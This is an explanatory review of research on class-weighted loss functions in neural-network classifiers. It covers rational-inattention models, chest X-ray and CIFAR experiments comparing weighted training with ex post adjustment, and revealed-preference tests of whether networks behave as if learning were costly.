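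Whether networks face such choices is an empirical question. A network with many features to learn could plausibly use its capacity for signs that confirm an illness or for signs that rule it out, and no single measure of informativeness would rank the results.

Even if the unweighted network is more informative overall, it may not be more useful to a doctor who knows something the network doesn't, such as the patient's history. Gans notes that the unweighted network then has to be more informative within each group of patients with the same history, which an overall comparison does not guarantee.

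### The condition on the weights

For cross-entropy, $\Delta$ is convex only if neither weight is above 1, the value of both weights in ordinary cross-entropy. The ratio of weighted to unweighted curvature runs from $w_1$ at a belief of zero to $w_0$ at a belief of one, so a weight above 1 makes the weighted curve bend more sharply than the unweighted one at the corresponding end.

Only the last row of the earlier table satisfies this condition. In that row, engineers leave the penalty for errors on ill patients unchanged and divide the penalty for errors on healthy ones by 99. Unequal weights that average 1 always fail the condition, because at least one of them must be above 1. Gans says that the condition needs checking for common ways of scaling the weights, and that weighting can make a network more informative when the condition fails.

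In his model, the scale can completely reverse the result. Suppose the information cost is $\kappa$ times the mutual information between the network's output and the illness. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the reward and the cost are both proportional to mutual information, so the network learns everything if $\kappa$ is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1.

- With $\kappa = 0.2$ and weights of 1.98 and 0.02, unweighted training gives perfect knowledge. Weighted training in the clinic where 1% are ill divides patients into those with no risk and those with a 32% risk. Where half the patients are ill, it teaches the network nothing.
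- With $\kappa = 2$ and weights of 99 and 1, unweighted training teaches the network nothing in either clinic. Weighted training divides patients into those with no risk and those with a 99% risk.

The ratio of the weights is the same in both cases. Real networks don't learn in this all-or-nothing way, but the example shows that whether weighting weakens learning depends on the scale of the weights and the cost of information.

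The same caution applies when Gans uses his theorem to compare unweighted losses. He concludes that cross-entropy produces more informative beliefs than the Brier score because its Bayes risk is more sharply curved at every belief. But tripling the Brier score raises the curvature of its Bayes risk to 6 at a belief of 50%, compared with 4 for cross-entropy, and the theorem no longer ranks the two losses. Gans accepts that rescaling a loss can overturn such comparisons.

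### More than two outcomes

Autor and colleagues derive the best report for any number of classes, and they expect the distortion to grow as the problem becomes more complex. Gans's theorem is strongest with two outcomes. He extends it to more, but a belief is then a list of probabilities, and two sets of beliefs can differ in many more ways. One network might separate bacterial from viral pneumonia while another separates pneumonia from heart disease. With more outcomes, it is much harder to defend the assumption that one network is always more informative than the other. Gans considers this assumption typically implausible for text generation by a language model, which has an enormous number of possible outcomes, and he analyses training on human feedback with different mathematics.

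This leaves a gap between theory and evidence. Autor and colleagues found that weighted training backfired in experiments with several classes. When three of them studied pneumonia detection with two classes, they found only a small effect in the same direction.

### Does gradient descent behave like a learner with costs?

Caplin, Martin and Marx tested the choosing part of the model. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays, with 50%, 90% or 99% of the weight on the pneumonia class. They sorted the networks' scores into ten groups and compared the scores in each group with the share of its patients who had pneumonia. The scores matched the true shares only when the weights were equal, but all three sets of scores were close to the values given by the formula for the best weighted report.

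Caplin and colleagues call such scores loss-calibrated, meaning that replacing every instance of one score with another would not lower the loss. They prove that scores are loss-calibrated exactly when they could have come from a learner that receives a signal, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and reports optimally. This is good evidence that engineers can recover a weighted network's beliefs from its reports, but not evidence about learning, because an uninformative network can also be loss-calibrated.

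The flattening itself does not depend on imagining a learner that weighs costs and benefits. The number that a classifier's last step turns into a probability is usually the log odds of illness, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. A 99-to-1 weighting adds $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, to the best log odds for every patient. A network can make this change by adjusting a single constant in its last layer. If its log odds for a patient are then wrong by a small amount $e$, the extra expected loss is about

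$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^2\,q(1-q)\,\frac{w_0w_1}{w_0+q(w_1-w_0)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the ratio in the table of weights, and it equals 1 without weighting. The same flattening therefore affects gradient descent when it adjusts the network's parameters. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, an error about a patient at 50% produces a correction only 4% as strong as it would without weights.

Autor and colleagues report that weaker corrections leave the network worse off on the weighted loss, but it is less clear why. In Gans's model, $Q_w$ is the best available trade-off between weighted loss and information cost. If $Q_0$ achieves a lower weighted loss, it must therefore have a higher information cost, and weighted training must have saved something by learning less. A learner with a fixed capacity and no other cost could not do worse on the weighted loss by minimising it directly. But the two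 networks being compared have the same number of parameters and train on the same images, so the saving is not obviously in computing time or data. It may lie in how far the parameters have to move, or the model may be wrong about the cause.

A rival explanation from statistics is that weights make a network depend heavily on a few cases. If 100 of 10,000 patients are ill and each counts 99 times, the ill patients carry half the total weight, and a standard rule from survey statistics puts the effective sample size at only 396. Noise in those few images could then hurt the network's predictions even if its incentives were perfect. Autor and colleagues discuss a related result, which favours unweighted estimates when the noise is the same for every observation. They reply that, by this reasoning, unweighted training should do better even without a later adjustment, whereas in their experiments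 weighted training beat unadjusted predictions. This reply is not convincing, because the weighted loss penalises probabilities that match the true frequencies. Unadjusted predictions would therefore score badly on it however accurate they were. The statistical explanation also predicts that unweighted training should do better once engineers make the adjustment.

### When users struggle with probabilities

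The separation theorem assumes that users can turn a probability into the right decision without effort. Gans doubts this, citing a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI system gave radiologists well-calibrated probabilities. Many radiologists overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own.

Gans therefore adds a second information cost, this time for the user. The user either ignores the network and acts on the prior, or uses it and pays $\lambda_u$ for each nat of information that it provides. Since weighted training produces a less informative network under the earlier assumptions, the network is also cheaper to use. If people use both networks, weighted training is better when

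$$\lambda_u > \frac{\text{decision value lost through weighting}}{\text{nats of information saved}}.$$

For the cautious doctor in the worked example, we can compare the networks trained at $t=0$ and $t=0.5$, with the second standing in for weighted training. The first network provides 0.300 nats of information and the second 0.167. The doctor's loss from wrong decisions is 0.17 with the first and 0.34 with the second. The critical price is the difference in loss divided by the difference in information, or $0.169/0.133 = 1.27$. The table shows the sum of the cost of attention and the loss from decisions.

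| Price per nat | Network trained at $t=0$ | Network trained at $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.70 (ignored) | 0.68 |
| 2.5 | 0.70 (ignored) | 0.70 (ignored) |

At a price of 2, a doctor given the more informative network finds it too demanding to use and treats everyone, but would still use the less informative one. Gans offers this as an explanation of why people ignore accurate tools.

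The reversal requires that users take the network's output without simplifying it. If they could simplify it for free, they could reduce the better network's output to whatever the weighted one provides, so they would never be worse off with the better network. Engineers can often simplify the output for them. If a doctor is used to a cut-off of 50%, engineers can train the network without weights, then convert each belief into the weighted report and show that number, or just show "treat" or "do not treat". Gans recommends considering such interfaces before building preferences into training.

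Mutual information is also a doubtful measure of the doctor's effort. Both networks in the example sort patients into two groups, and a doctor could follow either network's recommendation to treat equally easily. But in the model, the better network takes 80% more effort to use, purely because its recommendations are more accurate. The study of radiologists shows that people can misuse good probabilities, but not that they would make better decisions with a less informative network.

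## Experiments comparing weighted training with later adjustment

Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with ex post weighting, which applies the weights after training, on the same kinds of network. They scored both methods on the weighted loss. Weighted training did worse on average in all seven comparisons, even though training on the loss used for scoring should have given it an advantage.

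### X-rays and photographs

The X-ray experiments used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest images with automatically generated labels for 14 diseases. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label (including "no finding") and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. They took a 121-layer network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it for 40 epochs, or passes through the X-rays.

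Four of the experiments gave one condition 99 times the weight of each of the other classes. These conditions ranged from pneumonia, with 0.3% of the training images, to infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), with 10.5%. A fifth experiment weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, so that all classes had the same total weight.

The other two experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs divided equally into 10 and 100 classes. The network was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, again trained beforehand on other images. It was already nearly perfect on most classes, so Autor and colleagues put the 99-to-1 weight on the hardest class in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

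Autor and colleagues scale the weights so that the starting loss is the same with and without them. On CIFAR-10, this gives a weight of 9.2 for cats and 0.09 for everything else. For pneumonia, it gives a weight between 23 and 60, depending on how common the other diseases are. The favoured class has a weight above 1 in all six 99-to-1 experiments, so these experiments fail the condition in Gans's theorem, and the theorem could not have predicted their results.

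The second measure, classification utility, is the average weight of the cases that the network classifies correctly, and higher is better. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
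| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Inverse frequency (X-rays) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every experiment except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with ex post weighting had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training, so the random starting point does not explain the differences.

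The CIFAR percentages look large partly because there was little loss left to remove. On CIFAR-10, a network that ignored the photographs and always gave the best weighted report would have a loss of 0.47. Weighted training removed 93% of that loss, and ex post weighting removed 95%.

Classification utility improved less, and for two conditions it did not improve. A better probability changes this measure only if it changes which class ranks first. The measure is also noisy for rare conditions. The test set has only about 55 pneumonia cases, each heavily weighted, so a few patients could account for the 5.8% gain. Repeating the training five times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because it measures the randomness of training, not how the result would vary with other patients.

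Autor and colleagues also chose each run's best epoch by its score on the test data, separately for the two measures. Engineers normally use validation data to choose when to stop training, and look at the test data only once. Picking the best of 40 test scores makes both methods look better than they are, especially the one with more erratic scores. This cannot explain ex post weighting's lower pneumonia loss, which held at every epoch of every run. It could affect the infiltration result, where the gap is only 1.4%. The study is a working paper released in November 2025 and has not been peer reviewed.

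### Did the weights waste data?

Autor and colleagues attribute the result to weaker incentives to learn. The previous section raised a rival explanation, that heavy weights make a network depend on a few images. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives a rough idea of the possible damage:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

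Pneumonia cases are 0.3% of the training images and have 99 times the weight of the others, so the fraction is

$$\frac{(0.003 \times 99 + 0.997)^2}{0.003 \times 99^2 + 0.997} = \frac{1.674}{30.4} = 0.055.$$

By this measure, the roughly 64,000 training images are worth about 3,500 equally weighted ones.

The formula describes the noise in a weighted average rather than in a network, so it probably overestimates the waste here. Both networks have only the same 190 or so pneumonia images to learn from, which limits how well either can recognise the disease.

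Effective sample size only loosely matches the results across the experiments. The formula gives 4.0% for cardiomegaly, 4.8% for pneumothorax and 12.4% for infiltration, and infiltration showed the smallest gain from ex post weighting. But the formula gives 11.9% for cats and 4.0% for maple trees, and the percentage gain was larger for cats.

Autor and colleagues' reply that unadjusted predictions did worse than weighted training does not distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a patient's true risk of pneumonia is 1%. With weights of 99 and 1, reporting 1% has an expected weighted loss of 4.57, while reporting 50% has an expected weighted loss of 1.37. Both reports are based on the same knowledge, so unadjusted predictions would do much worse whether weights waste data, weaken incentives or do neither.

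The training details offer slightly better evidence. The X-ray network updated its parameters after every 16 images. Only about one batch in 21 contained a pneumonia case, and that one image then had 87% of the batch's weight. Weighted training therefore made occasional large updates that depended mostly on a single patient. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, each batch had 512 images, about 51 of them cats. Updates dominated by one image therefore can't explain the result for cats, although the network could still have fitted the cat images too closely.

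A third possibility for the X-rays is that the training program cut the learning rate at the wrong time. It cut the rate tenfold whenever the validation loss stopped improving. Fewer than 30 validation images showed pneumonia, so the weighted loss may have been too noisy to time the cuts well.

A more direct test would vary the number of training images while keeping the number of training steps fixed. If weighted training does worse because it wastes data, the gap between the methods should shrink as the number of images grows. If it does worse because the weights flatten the loss and slow learning, much of the gap should remain. The published results do not include this comparison, so they show that weighted training did worse on these tasks but do not explain why.

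### When every case has its own cost

Class weights treat all missed pneumonia cases alike. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave each example its own cost. Failing to flag an online comment costs 2.40 if all ten annotators called it toxic, but only 0.34 if they split six to four. They scored classifiers by normalised excess cost, which is the share of the total possible cost that a classifier's mistakes incur. Lower is better, and random guessing gets 50% on average.

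They used four real datasets and one artificial one. The costs came from annotators' votes on whether comments were toxic and whether turkeys in photographs were injured, from the distance to a blood-pressure threshold in health records, and from a language model's ratings of whether plants were wild or cultivated. The table compares four of the methods they tried. The third, which trains without costs and uses them only to set the cut-off, is the closest equivalent of ex post weighting.

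| Method | Comments | Blood pressure | Turkeys | Plants | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.76% | 14.83% | 4.16% | 10.39% | 0.50% |
| Training weighted by cost | 1.79% | 14.46% | 3.55% | 11.08% | 0.40% |
| Ordinary training, cost-based cut-off | 1.77% | 15.29% | 3.67% | 10.38% | 0.56% |
| Predicting the signed cost | 1.91% | 14.58% | 3.62% | 10.56% | 0.26% |

No method beat ordinary training on all the real datasets. Where a method did better, its 95% confidence interval overlapped with that of ordinary training. Weighted training had a lower cost than adjusting the cut-off after training on two real datasets and a higher cost on the other two. This result is weaker than Autor and colleagues', since weighting did not reliably worsen performance. The score also depends only on yes-or-no decisions, so it may not reflect changes in the probabilities behind them.

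The artificial data are the exception. Each example has 50 features, and its margin is a fixed weighted sum of those features plus a little random noise. The margin's sign is the label, and its size is the cost. Weighting by cost lowered the score by a fifth, and training a model to predict the margin nearly halved the score. Kang and Mussmann suggest that using costs in training helps when the features predict those costs, which they do almost perfectly here.

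The costs contain information about the rule that the labels lack. A label shows which side of the boundary an example is on, and the cost adds how far away it is. Even someone who knew the exact rule would score about 0.25%, because the noise moves some examples across the boundary. Predicting the margin reached 0.26%, so it recovered the rule almost completely. Because the costs supply this extra information, the improvement does not show that a network learns better when its loss matches the final score. In Autor and colleagues' experiments, the label determines the weight, so the weight adds no information about an image.

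On the plant data, weighting by cost raised the score in the table's results, which come from networks with frozen hidden layers where only the last layer was trained. When Kang and Mussmann trained all the layers, weighting lowered the score from 9.34% to 8.77%. They think the hidden layers may have learned features that predict the costs. This is a single result from one dataset, and the dataset's costs are doubtful. When Kang and Mussmann compared a language model's cost ratings with human votes on samples of the comments and turkey photographs, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.25.

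### Weights that fade during training

Older research suggests that weights may eventually stop mattering as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect. The same thing happened when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, although it took more than 100 epochs instead of the usual three or four.

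This happens because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its cross-entropy loss by making all its log odds larger. When the log odds $m$ in favour of the right answer are large, the loss on an example is about $e^{-m}$. A weight of 99 multiplies this loss by 99, which has the same effect as lowering $m$ by 4.6, and a shift of 4.6 matters less as the log odds grow. Earlier researchers had proved that a linear classifier trained on separable data ends up with a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton found similar behaviour in ordinary nonlinear networks.

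If this explanation is right, training methods that stop the log odds from growing should preserve the weights' effect. A penalty on large parameters does this, and it restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit the log odds and did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not identify why. They also found that removing images of one class changed the network's predictions, and that weighting the remaining images did not undo the change.

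Later work has supported the basic finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan gave a theoretical account of it in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that weighting had an effect early in training on CIFAR-10 that later faded. In that study, however, penalising large parameters did not restore the effect when the classes were unequal in size, so the proposed remedy has weaker support than the finding itself.

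Weights can damage learning early in training even if their influence fades later. In Autor and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, both methods had their lowest loss within the first ten epochs, when weights still have a strong influence. Their X-ray network also used batch normalisation.

Byrd and Lipton compared the classes that networks chose, not their hidden layers. On a typical test image, 82% of their 17 models trained with different weightings agreed, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely. The weighting had little effect on the final decisions, but networks can reach the same decisions with different hidden features.

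### Separating the hidden layers from the last layer

Researchers can test whether weighting harms the hidden features by freezing them and training a new last layer. If two networks still differ after the same retraining, the difference must come from the features.

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) took this approach to datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. It compared showing the network every class equally often, which on average has the same effect as weighting, with showing it every image equally often, which lets the common classes dominate. Showing every image equally often produced better features. The best results came from training the features this way and balancing the classes only afterwards, in the last layer.

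This is the nearest precedent for Autor and colleagues' result, and it locates the harm in the hidden layers. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) cites a second group that reached the same conclusion. But the finding fits both explanations for the X-ray results, because a network repeatedly shown the same few rare images could learn poor features due to noise as easily as due to weak incentives.

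A simpler correction leaves even the last layer alone. Menon and colleagues proposed subtracting an offset from a trained network's score for each class, a method called logit adjustment. If $z_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is its share of the training data, the new score is

$$z_c - \tau \ln \pi_c,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\tau = 1$, this raises the score for a class with a 0.3% share by 5.8 and barely changes the score for a very common one.

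With $\tau = 1$, applying the softmax to the new scores gives the same probabilities as dividing each original probability by the class's share and rescaling, so logit adjustment is ex post weighting with inverse-frequency weights. Autor and colleagues' fifth X-ray experiment compared this correction with weighted training, and the correction had a 3.7% lower loss. With two classes, the correction amounts to moving the cut-off, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out.

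Logit adjustment has two main weaknesses. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) notes that logit adjustment needs calibrated probabilities to give unbiased predictions. It also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for rare classes, because a few training images may not show the class's full variety. Both weaknesses would apply to ex post weighting for pneumonia.

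An offset also cannot improve the features. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) points out that it moves the decision boundary without changing the representation. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) suggests that such corrections may fall short of methods that address imbalance throughout training. That remains possible, since weighting is only one of those methods. Menon and colleagues also proposed a version that builds the offsets into the training loss.

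#### Features that the output ignores

The clearest evidence that outputs and hidden features can differ comes from research on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not in general. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most pictures show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. A network that relies on the background can do well on average but fail on waterbirds over land.

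Kirichenko and colleagues, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), and Izmailov and colleagues found a remedy that takes little compute. They trained the network normally, froze its hidden layers, and retrained only the last layer on new images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose considerably. Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the hidden layers have discarded, so the hidden layers must already have contained usable information about the birds, to which the original last layer had given too little weight compared with the background.

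Later researchers found that retraining sometimes helped even when the new images were as unbalanced as the old ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first considered neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point while those of new images do not. They found little sign of it, even after training for more than three times as long as usual.

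They then varied the balance of the data in both stages, keeping the amount of data fixed. In each class, the smaller group ranged from 5% of the larger group's size to equal size. Retraining improved results significantly only when the new data were better balanced than the original training data. On Waterbirds and a set of online comments, a retrained network's accuracy on its worst group closely tracked that of a network trained entirely on data with the same balance, with correlations above 0.9. Much of the gain from retraining therefore came from better-balanced data, sometimes through weights that improved the balance without group labels.

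Hill and colleagues tested weighted training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the network has to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare. Networks trained with extra weight on the smaller class did very badly on their worst group. Hill and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, using new images and balancing the classes. Accuracy on the worst group rose to within one standard deviation of the best result from any method of balancing the classes in full training. On this dataset, weighted training had damaged the outputs but left the hidden features largely usable.

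That differs from the conclusion about long-tailed data, where balancing the classes from the start produced worse features. The tasks differ in several ways that could matter. CelebA has two classes instead of many, and its network started from features learned on a much larger photo collection.

Autor and colleagues' networks also started from features learned elsewhere, so either result could apply to them. Their comparison uses only the outputs, so it doesn't show which layers cause the harm. To find out, someone could take the hidden layers from both X-ray networks and train a new last layer on each with an unweighted loss. If the gap in weighted loss disappeared, the weighted network's hidden layers would have kept the relevant information, and the harm would have come from its last layer. If the gap remained, weighting would have made the features less useful for diagnosis.

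## Tests of whether networks behave as if learning were costly

Autor and colleagues found that networks trained on a weighted loss did worse on that loss than networks trained without the weights. Rational inattention can explain any single result like this if we assume that the better information was too costly to learn. Researchers can test the theory by training the same kind of network on several losses and checking whether one fixed set of costs explains what it learned in every case.

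Economists call this approach revealed preference, and they first applied it to shoppers. Suppose someone who likes saving money buys apples when pears are cheaper and pears when apples are cheaper. No fixed ranking of the two fruits explains both purchases. Learners also make mistakes, so a researcher testing them needs to know the correct answer in each case as well as the learner's answer. Engineers already collect both whenever they test a classifier. They also know the loss, because they set it, whereas an economist has to guess what a person wants.

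### The two conditions

The first condition concerns choosing. Let $P^L(a,y)$ be the share of test cases in which a network trained on loss $L$ reports $a$ and the truth is $y$. For every report $a$ that the network gives, and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_y P^L(a,y)\,L(a,y) \le \sum_y P^L(a,y)\,L(a',y).$$

This is loss calibration, which economists call "no improving action switches". It covers only replacing every instance of one report with another, because the data do not show whether the network could distinguish between two cases that received the same report.

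The second condition concerns learning. Number the losses, and let $Q_n$ be the beliefs that a network forms when engineers train it on loss $n$. Let

$$G_{mn} = E[B_m(Q_n)]$$

be the average loss under loss $m$ when the information comes from training on loss $n$ and the reports make the best use of it. The difference $D_{mn} = G_{mn} - G_{mm}$ is the change in loss $m$ from swapping in what the network learned under loss $n$.

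In the feasible-set model, the network can learn any representation in a fixed set, and training selects the best one for the loss. Any representation learned under loss $n$ was also available under loss $m$, so substituting it for the one learned under $m$ cannot reduce loss $m$. Every $D_{mn}$ must therefore be at least zero.

The cost-based model allows a swap to lower the loss if the information it brings in is more expensive. As in Gans's model, training minimises

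$$E[B_m(Q)] + K(Q),$$

where the cost $K$ depends on what the network learns but not on the loss. (A 2024 revision of the main paper on this test prints a minus sign before $K$, but its inequalities require a plus.) If $K_m$ is the cost of what the network learned under loss $m$, then $K_m - K_n$ can be at most $D_{mn}$. Around any cycle of losses that returns to its start, the cost differences add up to zero, so

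$$D_{12} + D_{23} + \dots + D_{k1} \ge 0.$$

The cycle condition is that no cycle of swaps lowers the total loss. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that, conversely, if a network passes both conditions, some set of costs explains its behaviour. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) describes these costs as shadow prices. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) notes that any learner that fits the feasible-set model also passes the cycle condition.

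The table shows a made-up case from the main paper.

| | Information learned under loss 1 | Information learned under loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on loss 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scored on loss 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network trained on loss 1 would have done better with the other network's information, which contradicts the feasible-set model. A cost could explain this only if the second network's information cost at least 1 more than the first network's. But the network trained on loss 2 gained only 0.5 from having it, so the extra cost can be at most 0.5, and no cost satisfies both requirements. If the bottom-left entry were 2 instead of 1, any extra cost between 1 and 1.5 would explain both networks' choices.

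With two losses, the cycle condition is the inequality Gans derived to prove his contraction theorem, so the theorem would not apply to a network that failed the test.

### Three sets of weights on chest X-rays

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied both conditions to a network based on CheXNeXt, an influential system for detecting chest diseases. They used the same X-rays as in their test of weighted scores, of which 1.27% were labeled as pneumonia. They set the weight on pneumonia to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 and the weight on health to the remainder out of 1. For each weighting, they trained 480 networks on different parts of the data and gave each X-ray the average score from the 96 networks that had it in their test set.

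The scores again matched the formula for the best weighted report, so the first condition held. The learner was an average of 96 networks, and the averaging probably helped. A single network might not have met the condition, because single deep networks are often overconfident.

The next table gives the values of $G$, multiplied by 100.

| Weight used for scoring | Information from weight 0.7 | Information from weight 0.9 | Information from weight 0.99 |
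|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

If the feasible-set model were correct, the network trained with each row's weight should have the lowest loss in that row. Instead, the networks trained with a weight of 0.7 had the most useful information in every row. Caplin and colleagues rejected the feasible-set model with a p-value of 0.0014, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

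The losses in each row are close together. At a weight of 0.99, a network that ignored the X-rays and always gave the best constant report would score 1.54 on the table's scale. Training with that weight achieved about 97% of the improvement over this score that was possible with the information from the 0.7 networks. The p-value also reflects only the choice of X-rays used for scoring, because Caplin and colleagues resampled the finished predictions and did not retrain the networks on new samples.

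### How narrowly the cost-based model passed

The estimates satisfied the cycle condition, so Caplin and colleagues could not reject the cost-based model. In units of 0.00001, using the information from the 0.9 networks raises the 0.7 loss by 2.548, while using the information from the 0.7 networks lowers the 0.9 loss by 2.529. Together, the two swaps add only 0.019. Every cycle that includes the 0.99 loss adds at least 5.47, so the result depends on the 0.7 and 0.9 pair.

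Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), the published version of the paper, reports in a footnote that the condition held in 53% of the bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data). In the other 47%, no set of costs could explain the results. The data are therefore compatible with the cost-based model but provide little evidence for it.

Caplin and colleagues reply that their test was powerful, because any other matching of what the networks learned to the three losses would have failed. The other matchings would have failed, but that is true of any pass without ties, however narrow. The cycle condition holds exactly when the actual matching has the lowest total loss of the six possible matchings, so unless there is a tie, the other five must fail. Here the total is 0.0847, and swapping the information from the 0.7 and 0.9 networks would raise it by only 0.0000002. If what a network learned had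 nothing to do with its loss, the networks would still have a one-in-six chance of passing.

The near-tie also means there is no sign that the 0.9 networks adapted to their loss. Their information was worse than the 0.7 networks' by almost the same amount on both losses, as it would be if the heavier weight had simply made learning worse. A network that ignored the weights and learned exactly the same thing each time would have a sum of zero and would also pass.

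#### The scale of the losses

The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying both weights in the 0.9 loss by 1.01 would not change the best reports. Caplin and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, which cancels most of the effect of rescaling a loss, so the networks should learn almost exactly what they learned before. But the swap that removed 2.529 would now remove 2.554, and the cycle would add up to −0.006, so the same predictions would fail the test.

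The problem also arises beyond the near-tie. If rescaling a loss has no effect on what a network learns, then scaling up the loss enough will make any swap that lowers it bring the total for its cycle below zero. Such a network can pass the cost-based test at every scale only if no swap ever lowers a loss, which is the condition for the feasible-set model. Caplin and colleagues rejected that model, so a single fixed cost could explain their networks at every scale only if rescaling the loss changed what the networks learned. Researchers could check whether it does by training on the same weights at several scales.

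### Recovering the costs

If a network passes, the inequalities also give bounds on its costs. Only differences between costs affect behaviour, so Caplin and colleagues set the cost of what the 0.99 networks learned to zero. In the same units of 0.00001, the bounds are then:

| Pseudo-cost | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the 0.7 networks | 6.993 | 12.467 |
| Information from the 0.9 networks | 4.463 | 9.938 |
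| Difference between the two | 2.529 | 2.548 |

The cost of learning must fall as the weight on pneumonia rises, because the information learned becomes less useful under every loss function. Caplin and colleagues consider this sensible. A lower weight on pneumonia puts more weight on healthy patients, who are far more common, so costly learning is more worthwhile.

They also point out that the data almost completely determine the relationship between the costs for 0.7 and 0.9. But the range is narrow because the data nearly failed the test, since its width in the last row, 0.019, is the sum of the two swaps. In nearly half the bootstrap samples, no costs satisfied all the inequalities, so the narrow range does not mean that the relationship was measured precisely.

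### Tests that infer the goal as well

In an earlier study, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) tested image classifiers without treating the loss as known. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and five network designs, from the early LeNet to ResNet-50, and by their count examined 200 networks. Each test compared 20 networks of the same design, trained for 10 to 200 epochs in steps of 10. For each network they inferred a cost for its information and a utility, meaning a value for every combination of true class and answer.

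All the designs passed, by what Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call a large margin. But the test is very easy to pass, because it gives each network 100 utility values and a cost, or 2,020 free numbers for 20 networks. Suppose one network classifies 60% of images correctly and another 80%. If a correct answer is worth 0.5 to the first and 1 to the second, and the second network's information costs 0.15 more, neither would do better with the other's accuracy and information cost.

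| | With the 60% network's information | With the 80% network's information |
|---|---|---|
| First network's payoff | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Second network's payoff | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Each network's choice appears to be the best one for that network. The same method works for any set of networks with different accuracies, provided that the images a network labels as cats are more often cats than anything else, and likewise for the other classes. Nearly any set of competent classifiers would therefore pass the test, whether or not training trades off accuracy against cost.

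Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also ran a stricter version of the test, in which all 20 networks share one utility and differ only in the weight on the cost of information. The example passes this version too, if the weight is twice as large for the less accurate network. For the 20 networks, the average margin fell from 0.0087 to 0.0004. The margin measures the slack in the tightest inequality relative to the size of the utilities, and it is zero for a classifier that guesses at random. Without another benchmark, it is hard to say what margin would count as large.

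The inferred utilities were sensitive to small changes in training. For the VGG16 design, the simplest utility that fitted the data made classifying trucks correctly about 100 times as valuable as classifying ships correctly. With a slightly different schedule for lowering the learning rate, ships became 12 times as valuable as trucks. Many different utilities probably fit the data, and the method picks one of them somewhat arbitrarily, since such a small change in training is unlikely to have altered the network's trade-off between the two classes this much.

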